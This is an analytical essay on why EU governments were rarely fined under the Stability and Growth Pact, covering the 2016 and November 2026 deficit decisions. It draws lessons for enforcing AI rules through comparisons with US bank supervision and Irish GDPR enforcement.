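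Spain and Portugal tested the new fines in 2016. Both had missed their deficit targets for 2015, when Spain's deficit was about 5 per cent of GDP and Portugal's was over 4. In July the Council found that neither had taken effective action, so the Commission had to recommend a fine. At the full rate, Spain would have owed about €2.2 billion and Portugal about €360 million. The law let the Commission reduce the amount in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government. The Commission recommended reducing both fines to zero, and in August the ministers agreed. Spain got two more years to correct its deficit and Portugal got until the end of 2016. The Commission also had to consider suspending EU funds, but decided against it that November after judging both countries to be back on course.

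Ministers had refused to follow the Commission in 2003, but in 2016 they accepted both its call for a finding against the two countries and its call for no punishment. The reverse vote never mattered, because the Commission chose leniency before ministers had a penalty to reject.

### New spending limits and a defence exemption

The EU suspended its normal budget requirements from March 2020, when the pandemic began, until the end of 2023. By then governments had agreed on another reform, which took effect in April 2024.

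Each government now negotiates a plan of four to seven years with the Commission, and the Council turns it into a ceiling on the yearly growth of net expenditure. Net expenditure is public spending minus interest payments and a few other items, adjusted for changes in taxes, so a government can spend more than planned if it raises taxes to pay for it. The 3 and 60 per cent limits remain, but the Council looks mostly at a country's spending to judge whether it is correcting its deficit. The reform also cut the final fine, in the hope that ministers would be more willing to impose a small one.

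In July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France, Italy and Poland. Romania had been in one since 2020. In 2025 the Council found that Romania had taken no effective action, but Romania is outside the euro and faced no fine.

Russia's war against Ukraine then led to a large exemption. The Pact's national escape clause lets a country exceed its spending ceiling in exceptional circumstances. In 2025 the Commission invited governments to use it to spend up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year above the ceiling for four years, provided the extra money went to defence. By November 2026 the clause covered energy security as well.

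The exemption can determine whether a country counts as over the limit. The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) reports that Bulgaria's deficit was 3.5 per cent in 2025, but the Commission treated it as compliant because part of the excess came from defence spending.

### The decisions of November 2026

The Commission reviewed every member state's budget on 24 November 2026. Ten countries were in the procedure, and the Commission recommended tougher steps against two of them.

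| Commission's position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Procedure stays open, with no new step for now | Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |
| The Council should find that the government has taken no effective action | Bulgaria, Hungary |
| Deficit over 3 per cent, but no procedure yet | Germany |

The first eight procedures are "in abeyance". According to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026), the Commission takes no further step during this time, but the government must still follow the Council's recommendation. The Commission will review the procedures in spring 2027, when it has final figures for 2026. It may then propose closing Italy's, because it expects the Italian deficit to fall below 3 per cent once it allows for defence and energy.

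Officials used the same word in 2003, but for a different act. That year, ministers suspended two procedures to avoid steps the Commission had called for. In 2026 the Commission itself saw no reason to go further for the moment, and no minister overrode it. A critic can still call the 2026 decision too gentle, but it followed the procedure.

Belgium shows how a country with a large deficit can comply with the rules. Its net expenditure was on course to grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026, under a ceiling of 2.5 per cent. The forecast for 2027 was 3.1 per cent, over the ceiling, but the excess fitted within the 0.7 per cent of GDP that Belgium may use for defence. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission expects Belgium's deficit to be 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2028 if no new measures are taken, the highest in the euro area together with France's. Commission officials stressed that compliance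 did not mean the public finances were in good shape.

Hungary's net expenditure grew by 9.4 per cent in 2025, which put spending above its ceiling by 2 per cent of GDP, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). The Commission expected growth of 11.5 per cent in 2026 and an excess of 3 per cent of GDP. If the Council agrees that Hungary has not acted, the Commission will recommend a new path for correcting the deficit, and Hungary will again risk losing EU funds.

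Bulgaria may become the first country to pay a fine for its deficit. It adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, and the Council opened a procedure against it in July, when the Commission expected a deficit of 4.1 per cent for the year. By November the Commission expected about 5 per cent, and it concluded that the government had not responded adequately to the July recommendation. Dombrovskis called the Bulgarian and Hungarian cases "particularly serious". The proposed fine is about €25 million, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's article *ЕК иска България да бъде глобена заради бюджетния свръхдефицит* (2026). At the 2011 rate it would have been ten times as much. The Council can repeat the fine every six months until it decides that Bulgaria has acted, according to 李's *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

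At the end of November the fine was still only a recommendation. If the Council finds that Bulgaria has taken no effective action, the Commission must also propose suspending some of Bulgaria's EU funds. The Commission, quoted in The Sofia Globe's *European Commission* (2026), said that such a proposal does not suspend the funds automatically.

Prime Minister Roumen Radev called the proposal unfair (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026). He pointed out that Bulgaria held elections in April, got a new government in May and had no budget until late July, so the government had only a few months to obey a recommendation made that same month. Its plans for 2027 would reduce the deficit to 4.2 per cent, and Radev complained that other countries in the procedure were not reducing theirs at all. He described the fine as financially "symbolic"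 but damaging to the country's reputation. He also argued that earlier fines were so large that nobody ever imposed them, and that Bulgaria happened to be the first country to face the new scale of fines.

Bulgaria could join the euro only because the EU had judged in June 2025 that it met the conditions, including the one on deficits. Radev has said he suspects that the Commission had political reasons for that judgement. The Commission replied that it had used figures confirmed by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and that admission to the euro and the deficit procedure were separate decisions.

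The Commission treated Germany more patiently. It acknowledged that Germany's deficit broke the 3 per cent limit and that extra defence spending explained only part of the excess. But the unexplained part was small and the projections for 2026 were very uncertain, so it saw no case "at this stage" for opening a procedure based on a forecast. The Italian newspaper il Giornale called this a disgrace in the headline of its report, *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026).

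The Commission had some grounds for treating Bulgaria more strictly than Germany. Bulgaria's procedure was also based on a forecast, because its 2025 deficit counted as within the limit. But the Commission expected Bulgaria's deficit to exceed the limit by far more than defence spending could excuse, while it expected only a small unexplained excess in Germany. If the final figures in spring 2027 confirm a German breach and the Commission still waits, forecast uncertainty will no longer explain its decision.

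Germany is also one of several traditionally strict countries whose own budgets may now break the EU's rules. Of the 17 budget plans for 2027 that the Commission reviewed, it judged eight compliant, including those of France, Italy, Greece and Portugal. It saw a risk of non-compliance in the plans of Finland and Germany, and a risk of a more serious breach in six others, including that of the Netherlands. Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole*, remarks that this reverses the position of Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which had long championed austerity. Spain may also face a procedure in the spring. It was about €5.1 billion over its spending limit for 2026, according to Euronews' *Bruselas avisa de que España se expone a un procedimiento* (2026).

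### How often governments kept to the numbers

The procedure records what ministers decided, which may differ a good deal from what governments did. The small staff of the European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, checks the budgets directly. The database described in the Board's *Compliance Tracker* records only whether each country stayed within four numerical limits, regardless of exemptions or mitigating factors.

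| Limit | Test until 2024 | Test from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | At most 3% of GDP, or up to 3.5% for a single year | Same |
| Debt | At most 60% of GDP, or the excess falling by a twentieth a year on average over three years | At most 60% of GDP, or falling by at least 0.5 percentage points a year (1 point if above 90%) |
| Budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy | At the country's own target, or improving by 0.5% of GDP a year | A deficit of at most 1.5% of GDP, or a yearly improvement of 0.4 points (0.25 for countries with a longer plan) |
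| Growth of spending | No faster than the economy's long-run growth, minus a margin where the deficit still has to fall | Within the limit set by the Council |

From 1998 to 2021, the average country passed slightly more than half of these tests. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland passed two-thirds or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France passed a third or fewer. Countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP passed 33 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for countries with debts below 60 per cent.

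Low-debt countries have an advantage because they automatically pass one of the four tests. The relationship also runs both ways, since a government that keeps missing its deficit target adds to its debt. But the debt test alone can't explain a gap of 34 percentage points. Even if the seven most indebted countries had always failed it and the others had always passed, it would account for at most 25 points.

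The overall average is also partly hypothetical. The database applies all four tests back to 1998, although governments didn't adopt some of them until 2005 or 2011, and it scores countries for years before they joined the EU. The spending test had the worst results in the early years, when there was no spending limit to follow, and the results improved after the limit became law in 2011.

Compliance with the two simplest limits rose and fell with the economy, because deficits shrank in good years without much effort and grew in recessions. The exception was 2011 to 2013, when compliance with the deficit limit improved although the economy was weak. Most countries were then in the procedure or had taken emergency loans with strict conditions, and investors were demanding high interest rates. Any of these pressures could have forced governments to cut their deficits, so the period is poor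 evidence that the procedure itself worked.

National institutions also seem to matter. Countries that had independent budget watchdogs before 2011 passed about 20 percentage points more often than countries that set them up later. The watchdogs may have held governments to the rules, or governments that already cared about balanced budgets may have created them sooner.

Small breaches give the clearest sign that governments respond to enforcement. Since 2011 the Commission has tolerated a shortfall of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP against the spending limit and the adjusted budget balance, calling such a country "broadly compliant". Among the countries that missed these targets, the average shortfall then moved towards 0.5 per cent. Governments apparently learned how large a shortfall the Commission would accept, and the published tolerance may have encouraged small breaches. But shortfalls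 had been considerably larger in the Pact's first decade, so the worst offenders had also moved closer to the rule, and the tolerance may have helped to contain large breaches.

The tracker now extends to 2025. The tests for debt, the adjusted balance and spending all changed that year, so a better or worse score might come from the new definitions rather than a change in behaviour.

### Evidence that the 3 per cent limit held deficits down

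Limits can reduce deficits even when governments exceed them, so a pass rate of about half does not mean that the limits failed half the time. Suppose a government would have run a deficit of 7 per cent without the rules, and runs one of 4 per cent because of them. It fails the test, but the rules have had a large effect. To measure that effect, researchers have to estimate what deficits would have been without the rules.

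In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender did this by studying how deficits were distributed. If governments had ignored the 3 per cent limit, there would be no reason for an unusual number of deficits to be close to it. Caselli and Wingender estimated how EU countries' deficits would have been distributed without the Maastricht limit and compared this with the actual figures. They found a cluster around 3 per cent, and fewer large deficits and large surpluses than they had estimated.

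The limit therefore seems to have drawn governments towards it from both sides. Some borrowed less because of it. Others may have come to see 3 per cent as a normal amount to borrow, even in good years when they could have saved. The cluster could also come partly from governments moving spending off their books to report a figure just under the limit. Still, the cluster is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments ignored the limit because nobody fined them.

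The biggest deficit cuts came before the Pact applied. Italy had a deficit of around 10 per cent of GDP in the early 1990s and reported 2.7 per cent for 1997, the year on which the EU based its choice of the first euro members. Falling interest rates explain part of the drop, but Italy also imposed a special "tax for Europe" to get below the 3 per cent limit. Countries that missed the limit risked being kept out of the euro, but that threat ended once they joined. Bulgaria's deficit, for example, rose from 3 per cent in 2024, just before the EU approved its entry, to about 5 per cent in its first year as a euro member, although its finance ministry blames long-standing problems and years of political crisis.

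Governments sometimes corrected their deficits even after the Council had spared them a fine. Portugal cut its deficit to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, the year ministers cancelled its fine, and left the procedure in 2017. Spain took until June 2019, when the Council closed the last procedure from the financial crisis. No government had paid a fine in any of those procedures. Economic growth and very low interest rates made the corrections much easier, so they can't show that leniency works, but they do show that a government won't necessarily give up on the rule when its fine is cancelled.

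## Why governments were not fined for deficits, and what carries over to AI

The threat of a fine may have been enough to make some governments comply, but it clearly failed with others. Camilla Mariotto's study of the EU's budget recommendations to its members from 2002 to 2017 found that, from 2011, governments were more likely to follow a recommendation if ignoring it could bring sanctions or damage their reputation, according to a summary in D’Erman, Verdun and colleagues' *Policy Briefs of Journal of Common Market Studies* (2022). But the Council formally found that Belgium in 2013 and Spain and Portugal in 2016 had not taken effective action. The law then required the Commission to make a recommendation about a fine, but none of the three paid one. People disagree about who was responsible for that and whether it was a mistake.

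### Ministers judging their colleagues

Germany originally wanted automatic fines, but other governments refused to give up that much control, so finance ministers kept the final say (Heipertz and Verdun, 2005, *The Stability and Growth Pact*). Hardly anyone seems to have expected Germany and France, which had negotiated the rules between them, to be among the first to break them.

A minister who votes to punish a colleague may need that colleague's vote later. In November 2003 neither Germany nor France could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Only euro countries voted on whether to give Germany formal notice. Without Germany they had 60 votes, and the notice needed 40. France and Italy had 10 each, so they could block the notice with the help of any one other country. Gros writes in *Beware the EU dog that doesn’t bark* that Italy's deficit was also over 3 per cent.

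The best evidence that large countries got special treatment comes from an earlier stage of the Pact. Every year the Commission assesses each country's budget plans, and ministers can change the text before adopting it. Baerg and Hallerberg, in *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, compared the drafts and final versions of 224 assessments, covering 15 countries over 15 years from 1998. Ministers softened 67 of the drafts, or 30 per cent, including 11 of France's but only one of Spain's. With other factors held constant, the probability of a softer text was 0.27 for a smaller country and 0.41 for one of the four largest. Until about 2010, governments could vote on their own assessments.

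Baerg and Hallerberg think this helps explain why governments were not fined, because ministers have to identify a problem clearly before they can punish a country for ignoring it. Countries with more Eurosceptic voters got softer texts, as larger countries did, but the link with size weakened when the researchers left out France and Germany.

They also found that a country was more likely to get a softer text when others did, as one would expect if ministers were trading favours. However, they measured how others fared by a smoothed trend of the same softenings, so the finding mostly shows that leniency came in waves, which could result from bargaining or from a shock that affected everyone.

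In *Council Checks of the Commission under the European Semester*, a follow-up covering 2011 to 2018, Baerg and Hallerberg (2022) found that ministers still edited the texts on large countries more. But according to D'Erman and colleagues, size no longer predicted substantive changes. Favouritism among ministers had apparently declined, at least in these documents, but the EU still did not fine any government.

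### Reversing the vote

Under a 2011 reform called reverse qualified majority voting, a recommended fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers votes it down. Ordinarily, a proposal needs a qualified majority in its favour, currently 55 per cent of the countries voting, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population.

Suppose nine ministers with equal votes are judging a tenth, and a qualified majority is six. Four support a fine and five oppose it. The fine fails under the ordinary procedure, which requires six votes to adopt it, but stands under the reverse procedure, which requires six votes to block it.

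The reform still left it to the Commission to propose a fine, and the Commission seems to have become more cautious as its recommendations gained force. To take invented numbers, suppose that under the old rules the Commission requested a fine in 80 per cent of the cases that deserved one, and ministers approved a quarter of its requests. The chance of a fine would have been 20 per cent. If ministers approved every request under the new rules, but the Commission made one in only 5 per cent of deserving cases, the chance would fall to 5 per cent.

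*Walking the Tightrope* (Van der Veer, 2022) examines this change through decisions on Britain in 2008, Finland in 2010 and 2015, and Italy in 2018. In the two earlier decisions, the Commission pushed hard to open procedures despite political hostility to the EU in both countries. After 2011 it became more worried about a backlash, partly because the reforms had made it more responsible for enforcement. Before the reforms, ministers could easily block a penalty, so the Commission could be strict and let them take the blame for the outcome. Afterwards it would have to defend the penalty itself. Pohle (2019), in a dissertation on why the Commission hesitates to open procedures, emphasises that it lacks the legitimacy of an elected body. But the euro crisis also changed European politics in 2011, so we can't tell from four decisions how much of the new caution came from the voting rule.

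### Why the Commission held back

Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, interviewed 22 Commission and national officials about three occasions when the Commission could have moved towards a fine.

Belgium was the first case, in 2013. It had missed its deadline, and would have done so even without the cost of rescuing the bank Dexia. But the Commission made no recommendation about a fine. Olli Rehn, the responsible commissioner, argued that a fine would be retroactive, because the new law had taken effect only in December 2011 and most of Belgium's failures came before then. Officials also worried that Belgium might refuse to pay or go to court. Some thought the Commission's leniency towards France, which was about to get two more years to correct its deficit, had played a part.

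France's case in 2015 was less clear. By one method of calculation it had made the effort the Council asked for, and by another it had fallen short by 0.2 per cent of GDP. Pierre Moscovici, the economics commissioner, wanted to be flexible. He had been France's finance minister for part of the period under review. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the Commission, wanted to apply the rules more strictly, and about half a dozen other commissioners wanted to find that France had not taken effective action. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, backed Moscovici. France got two more years instead of three, as a concession to Dombrovskis.

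The Commission recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016, although the figures left little doubt that both countries had broken the deficit rules. Officials told Sacher that the public would not have understood a fine on countries just emerging from a severe slump, and that both governments had cooperated.

Sacher concludes that the Commission reports clear breaches, gives governments the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, and avoids fines in both because its leading members consider them inappropriate. Officials have a reason, though, to describe their leniency as a matter of principle. Moscovici also said that governments broadly agreed on cancelling the fines and that he wanted to avoid unnecessary divisions. According to Gros, even Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, reportedly lobbied commissioners against the fines. Ministers may therefore have got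 the leniency they wanted without first having to vote for it.

When reporters asked Juncker in 2016 why the Commission had given France leeway on its budget, he answered "because it is France", though Sacher acknowledges that he may have been joking. Favouritism towards large countries is a simpler explanation and a plausible one for France, but it can't explain why the Commission also spared Portugal.

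Gros points out that in 2003 the Commission pressed its case against France and Germany even though its president, Romano Prodi, had harshly criticised the Pact's rigidity. By 2016 it had more power to impose a fine but was less willing to use it. Individual commissioners may matter too. Dombrovskis, who lost the argument over France, is now the economics commissioner, and in November 2026 he announced the proposal to fine Bulgaria.

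### Nobody whose job is to bring the case

In *Solving the Enforcement Dilemma of the EU Fiscal Rules*, Dermine and Larch (2023) think that the EU can penalise governments but lacks a neutral advocate who would bring a case whenever the rules called for one. The Commission is supposed to fill this role, but it also makes political judgements about what a government should do. A mayor who decided which shopkeepers to prosecute would have a similar conflict of interest, because some of them would be valuable allies.

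In most areas of EU law, the Commission can bring an infringement action against a government that breaks the rules. If the government ignores the judgment, the Court of Justice can fine it. In 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay, because it had ignored a ruling on asylum. So the EU does penalise governments when judges make the decision. But the treaty rules out infringement actions for most of the excessive deficit procedure.

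The EU had other tools, but by 2023 it had made little use of any of them. Dermine and Larch note that the Court can annul an unlawful decision or rule that an institution has unlawfully failed to act, and that the EU had expanded its powers to withhold funds from countries that broke the budget rules.

The tools may equally have gone unused because nobody wanted to enforce the rules. Member states can also ask the Court to rule on a failure to act, yet even the governments that complained most about leniency seem never to have sought such a ruling over a deficit. A neutral advocate would probably have brought more cases, but it would not have persuaded ministers or judges to impose a penalty they thought unwise.

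### Whether leniency was sensible

The strongest defence of leniency is the old objection that the Pact's spending cuts deepen a recession. Suppose a cut worth 1 per cent of GDP reduces output by m per cent, and each 1 per cent fall in output adds half a percentage point to the deficit. The cut then lowers the deficit by only 1 − 0.5m percentage points.

| | Normal year (m = 0.5) | Deep recession (m = 1.5) |
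|---|---|---|
| Deficit reduction from a cut of 1% of GDP | 0.75 points | 0.25 points |
| Cut needed to lower the deficit by 1 point | 1.3% of GDP | 4% of GDP |
| Output lost as a result | 0.7% | 6% |

Economists disagree about the values of m. But if m is near 1.5 in a deep recession, a government that insists on meeting its deadline will do far more harm than one that waits.

A fine also adds to the deficit it punishes, but only slightly. Even the full fine of 2016 would have raised Spain's deficit only from about 5 per cent of GDP to 5.2. The stronger economic objection is to the cuts that the fine is meant to force.

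Baerg and Hallerberg found that the state of a country's economy made no difference to whether ministers softened its assessment. This suggests that weak economies don't explain the leniency in general, though they could explain it for Germany in 2003, when unemployment was at a record high, and for Spain and Portugal in 2016. The test isn't conclusive, since the Commission may already have allowed for a recession in its draft. Still, ministers also softened assessments in good years, when governments could have saved with little harm to the economy. Baerg and Hallerberg argue that some countries entered the euro crisis with weaker finances as a result.

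Governments also dealt with the risk of harsh penalties by writing exceptions into the rules. In 1996 France and Germany argued about how deep a recession had to be before it could excuse a large deficit. The French finance minister wanted the threshold to be a 0.5 per cent fall in output, and the German one wanted 1 per cent. According to Heipertz and Verdun, President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Helmut Kohl personally settled on 0.75 per cent because it was halfway between, with no economic reason for the figure. Since 2005 any fall in output has been enough. In 2005 France also wanted an exemption for defence spending, and governments got a large one 20 years later.

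Baerg and Hallerberg cite research suggesting that flexible rules help governments make deeper commitments, because they know they will have a way out in an emergency. But some governments can get exceptions more easily than others, and each new exception gives them another reason to argue that a breach doesn't count.

### What Bulgaria's case could show

Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, says the old fines were never used because they were too large, but that can't be the whole explanation, since in 2016 the Commission could have recommended a token amount and chose zero. Even if the smaller fine of €25 million hardly affects the budget, it may still lose a government votes. The Sofia Globe quotes Radev as saying that the opposition in Sofia uses it "with great enthusiasm".

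The next decisions could help separate the explanations:

| What happens | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The Commission presses for Bulgaria's fine and ministers block it | Ministers protect one another |
| The Commission itself recommends cancelling the fine, without an economic reason | The Commission avoids punishment |
| The EU fines Bulgaria but later spares a large country in a similar position | Large countries get special treatment |
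| The EU fines large and small countries in good years and spares both in recessions | Leniency is mainly economic |
| The EU starts fining countries of every size, in similar economic conditions to before | The old fines were too large |

A single decision will not settle the question, because a fine could have several causes. Bulgaria is small, the fine is new and Dombrovskis has long favoured stricter enforcement. Comparing Bulgaria with a large country a few years later would be more informative.

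### Punishing companies is easier than punishing governments

Companies rather than governments break AI rules, so leniency is possible at two levels. The national authority can overlook a company's breach, and the other members can overlook the authority's failure to act.

Most of the reasons for not fining governments don't apply to companies. A fine adds to a government's deficit but doesn't make an AI developer's model more dangerous. The European Commission has also been much more willing to fine companies. In 2018 it fined Google more than €4 billion for abusing the market power of its Android system. The Pact's record is therefore a poor guide to how the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will treat developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office may still hesitate to fine them, because most are American and a large fine could start a trade dispute.

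The Pact is a better guide to how members would treat one another. If a country fails to inspect AI companies because it lacks staff, fining its government takes away money that could pay for inspectors. Its partners may also hesitate to fine it because their own authorities are understaffed. The 2016 decisions suggest partners will be especially reluctant to punish a government that seems to be trying.

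The Commission can take a government to court for failing to set up or run its AI authority, because the treaty's ban on infringement actions covers deficits but not the AI Act. It would still have to decide to sue, and the conflict of interest that Dermine and Larch describe could discourage it. Most agreements outside the EU have no comparable court.

### A rule without a number

Budget rules are numerical, yet two official methods gave different results for France's fiscal effort in 2015. Many AI rules are less precise. An authority may have to decide whether a company managed its risks adequately, and experts can disagree about that in good faith.

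If the pattern in Sacher's cases carries over, enforcers will acknowledge clear breaches and give the benefit of the doubt in unclear ones. AI will produce many unclear ones, so the tendency towards leniency persists despite this difference and probably becomes stronger. It should be weakest for duties that are easy to check, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours. But the exceptions to the 3 per cent limit show that governments can make even a simple duty hard to judge.

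Governments with large deficits also face pressure from lenders, though that pressure is erratic. Before 2008, bond markets charged Greece only slightly more than Germany, and a few years later they demanded more than Greece could afford. But in 2018, rising borrowing costs helped persuade Italy to change its budget. No lender charges a government more because its AI inspectors are lax, and investors in AI companies based there may welcome lax inspection. Some of the budget discipline under the Pact came from markets, so an AI standard with equally weak penalties would probably achieve less.

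### When one country hosts the companies that matter most

France and Germany could delay a deficit case, but neither dominated the EU the way the United States and China dominate frontier AI, where they host nearly all the developers of the most advanced models. Reverse voting would do little to discipline either of them under a global standard, because it works only if the losing side accepts the result. Either country could leave the agreement far more easily than Germany could have left the euro over a fine.

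Governments judging each other on AI would also have different motives. Finance ministers are lenient partly because any of them may run a large deficit one day. Most countries will never host a frontier developer, so they have less reason to excuse lax enforcement of the rules on frontier models, although they may depend too heavily on the host country's products to act against it. The United States and China are rivals, so each would have a motive to find fault with the other, and other members might discount their accusations. Almost every country has companies to protect in ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, so governments are much more likely to excuse each other there, as the finance ministers do.

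The American state laws avoid part of this problem because they do not require states to judge one another. California hosts most of the leading American developers, but once New York's law takes effect, New York's attorney general will not need California's consent to sue one of them for breaking it. Lenient enforcement in California could still reduce the overall pressure on developers, especially since New York's fines are small, but California could not block a case as France and Germany did.

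The EU's AI Act may eventually test these explanations better than the Pact did, because different authorities will enforce parts of the same law at the same time. If the AI Office penalises developers while national authorities spare domestic companies for equally clear and serious breaches, that would suggest governments are protecting their own companies. But if the national authorities are just as lenient towards foreign companies, a shortage of staff or doubts about the rules would be a more likely explanation.

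## Does lax enforcement of AI rules pay?

A member gained from lax enforcement in the ten-member example, but the numbers were invented. Real gains depend on how much enforcers of the same rule differ, how companies respond and who bears the harm.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

AI rules have not been enforced for long enough to answer this question, but American banking has a long enforcement record. Banks with a state licence have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns conducting the regular examination at many of these banks under the same rules.

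In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used these turns to avoid a problem that spoils most comparisons of regulators. If banks under a certain regulator get good ratings, the regulator may be lenient, or sound banks may have chosen it. Here the examiners change on a fixed schedule, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare each bank with itself under different examiners between 1996 and 2010.

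Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades and so partly undid the federal decisions. A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the rating's usual variation over time. The gap was widest for ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Many AI rules leave similar room for judgement.

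Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits, although these effects were small. Some began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal team arrived. Bank lending grew just as fast under either supervisor, so the stricter federal supervision did not seem to reduce credit to the local economy.

It is less clear that leniency paid. States with relatively soft supervisors had more new banks, perhaps because leniency attracted them or because supervisors in fast-growing states were overstretched. These states also had more bank failures. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if the state had rated it much more gently than the federal supervisor had. These are correlations, and the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective. But a lenient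 state doesn't pay the whole cost of a failure, because depositors receive compensation from a federal insurance fund that banks across the country pay into.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. A typical rise in a state's unemployment (one standard deviation) widened the gap by about 50 per cent. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. They found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there, and examiners from lenient states were less likely to move into the industry. Concern for local jobs is the motive the free-rider argument predicts, but lack of expertise mattered too.

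### Ireland and the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied with the same wording in every member state since May 2018. If a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU base leads any case involving it. Google, Meta, TikTok and X all have their main EU base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises them for the whole EU. Authorities elsewhere can object to its draft decisions. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

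The board has repeatedly made Ireland enforce the rules more strictly. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about their data, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. The board called that inadequate, and the fine rose to €225 million. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a case about Facebook and Instagram in which the board made Ireland reverse its draft conclusion, which led to a €390 million fine. Ireland challenged the board's powers in court and lost, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025).

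The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the board had overruled 67 per cent of Ireland's decisions in EU investigations by May 2023 (ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023)). That percentage is based on very few decisions, since Ireland had finished only eight large cases by then.

Ireland has also been slow. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an earlier report by the same group, which found that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved in 2021. The commission's own *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to April 2023* is more favourable. The commission had concluded 75 per cent of the cross-border complaints it was leading, although a fifth of those from 2020 were still open. Of the concluded complaints, 83 per cent ended in an amicable settlement, which can satisfy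 the person who complained without changing how the company treats everyone else.

In March 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) still had 111 open complaints of all kinds from 2018 to 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Hundreds of DPC complaints still unresolved* (2026). The commission told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that about 2.5 per cent of complaints received before 2024 remained open. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

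Ireland's fines are now large but mostly uncollected. By April 2026 they came to €4.04 billion, of which the state had collected about €20 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's public list, *Fines*. A single €17 million fine on Meta accounts for most of the money collected. The rest is uncollected because of Irish law, not leniency by the commission. A company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal postpones that. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that WhatsApp could also challenge the European board's decision directly, and sent the case back to a lower court (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026)). A company may therefore pay nothing for many years after a strict decision.

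Lenient enforcement of the GDPR can't have brought Google and Facebook to Dublin, because both set up there long before it took effect in 2018. Leniency also loses Ireland money, since fines go to the Irish treasury. But corporation tax brought in about €28 billion in 2024 alone, roughly seven times all the data protection fines since 2018. A government would have good reason not to annoy the companies that pay much of that tax, although the Data Protection Commission is legally independent of the government.

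The other explanation is a shortage of resources. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes the Irish authority as understaffed and notes that some commentators refer to an "Ireland loophole". ICCL disputes that money was the main problem, because Ireland had the fifth-largest data protection budget in the European Economic Area by 2023.

Evidence from websites gives a broader picture than evidence from the large companies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) examined whether websites properly ask visitors for consent before tracking them, and found that compliance differed considerably between EU countries, even though they share the same law. Enforcement improved compliance, but websites in some countries with inactive regulators, such as Slovakia, improved as well, apparently because of enforcement elsewhere. Slovakia was, on a small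 scale, free riding on other countries' regulators. Websites in Slovenia, where the regulator lacked resources, did not improve in the same way.

The EU has now tried to speed up the large cases with a regulation that will generally require authorities to finish a cross-border investigation within 15 months, or 12 under a simplified procedure (eucrim, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). Complex cases can take another 12 months, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald (*New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*). The deadlines cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to another law firm, Matheson (*New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*), so they won't help anyone who complained in 2018. An authority can also meet a deadline and still impose only a small fine.

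### Races to the bottom in labour and pollution standards

If lax enforcement pays, we would also expect governments to copy it from one another. In a 2013 article, Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati tested this for workers' rights in 135 countries between 1985 and 2002. They found that when standards fell in some countries, standards tended to fall in others too. The pattern was stronger for governments' practices than for their laws. This is consistent with governments keeping respectable laws and competing through lax enforcement.

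Research on pollution is more divided. American states enforce many federal environmental laws, so here too the rules are largely the same but the enforcers differ. In 2006 Neal Woods found a race to the bottom in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. States relaxed enforcement when theirs was stricter than their competitors', but did not tighten it when theirs was laxer. A year later David Konisky found that, under the main federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste, states followed their competitors in tightening enforcement as well as in relaxing it.

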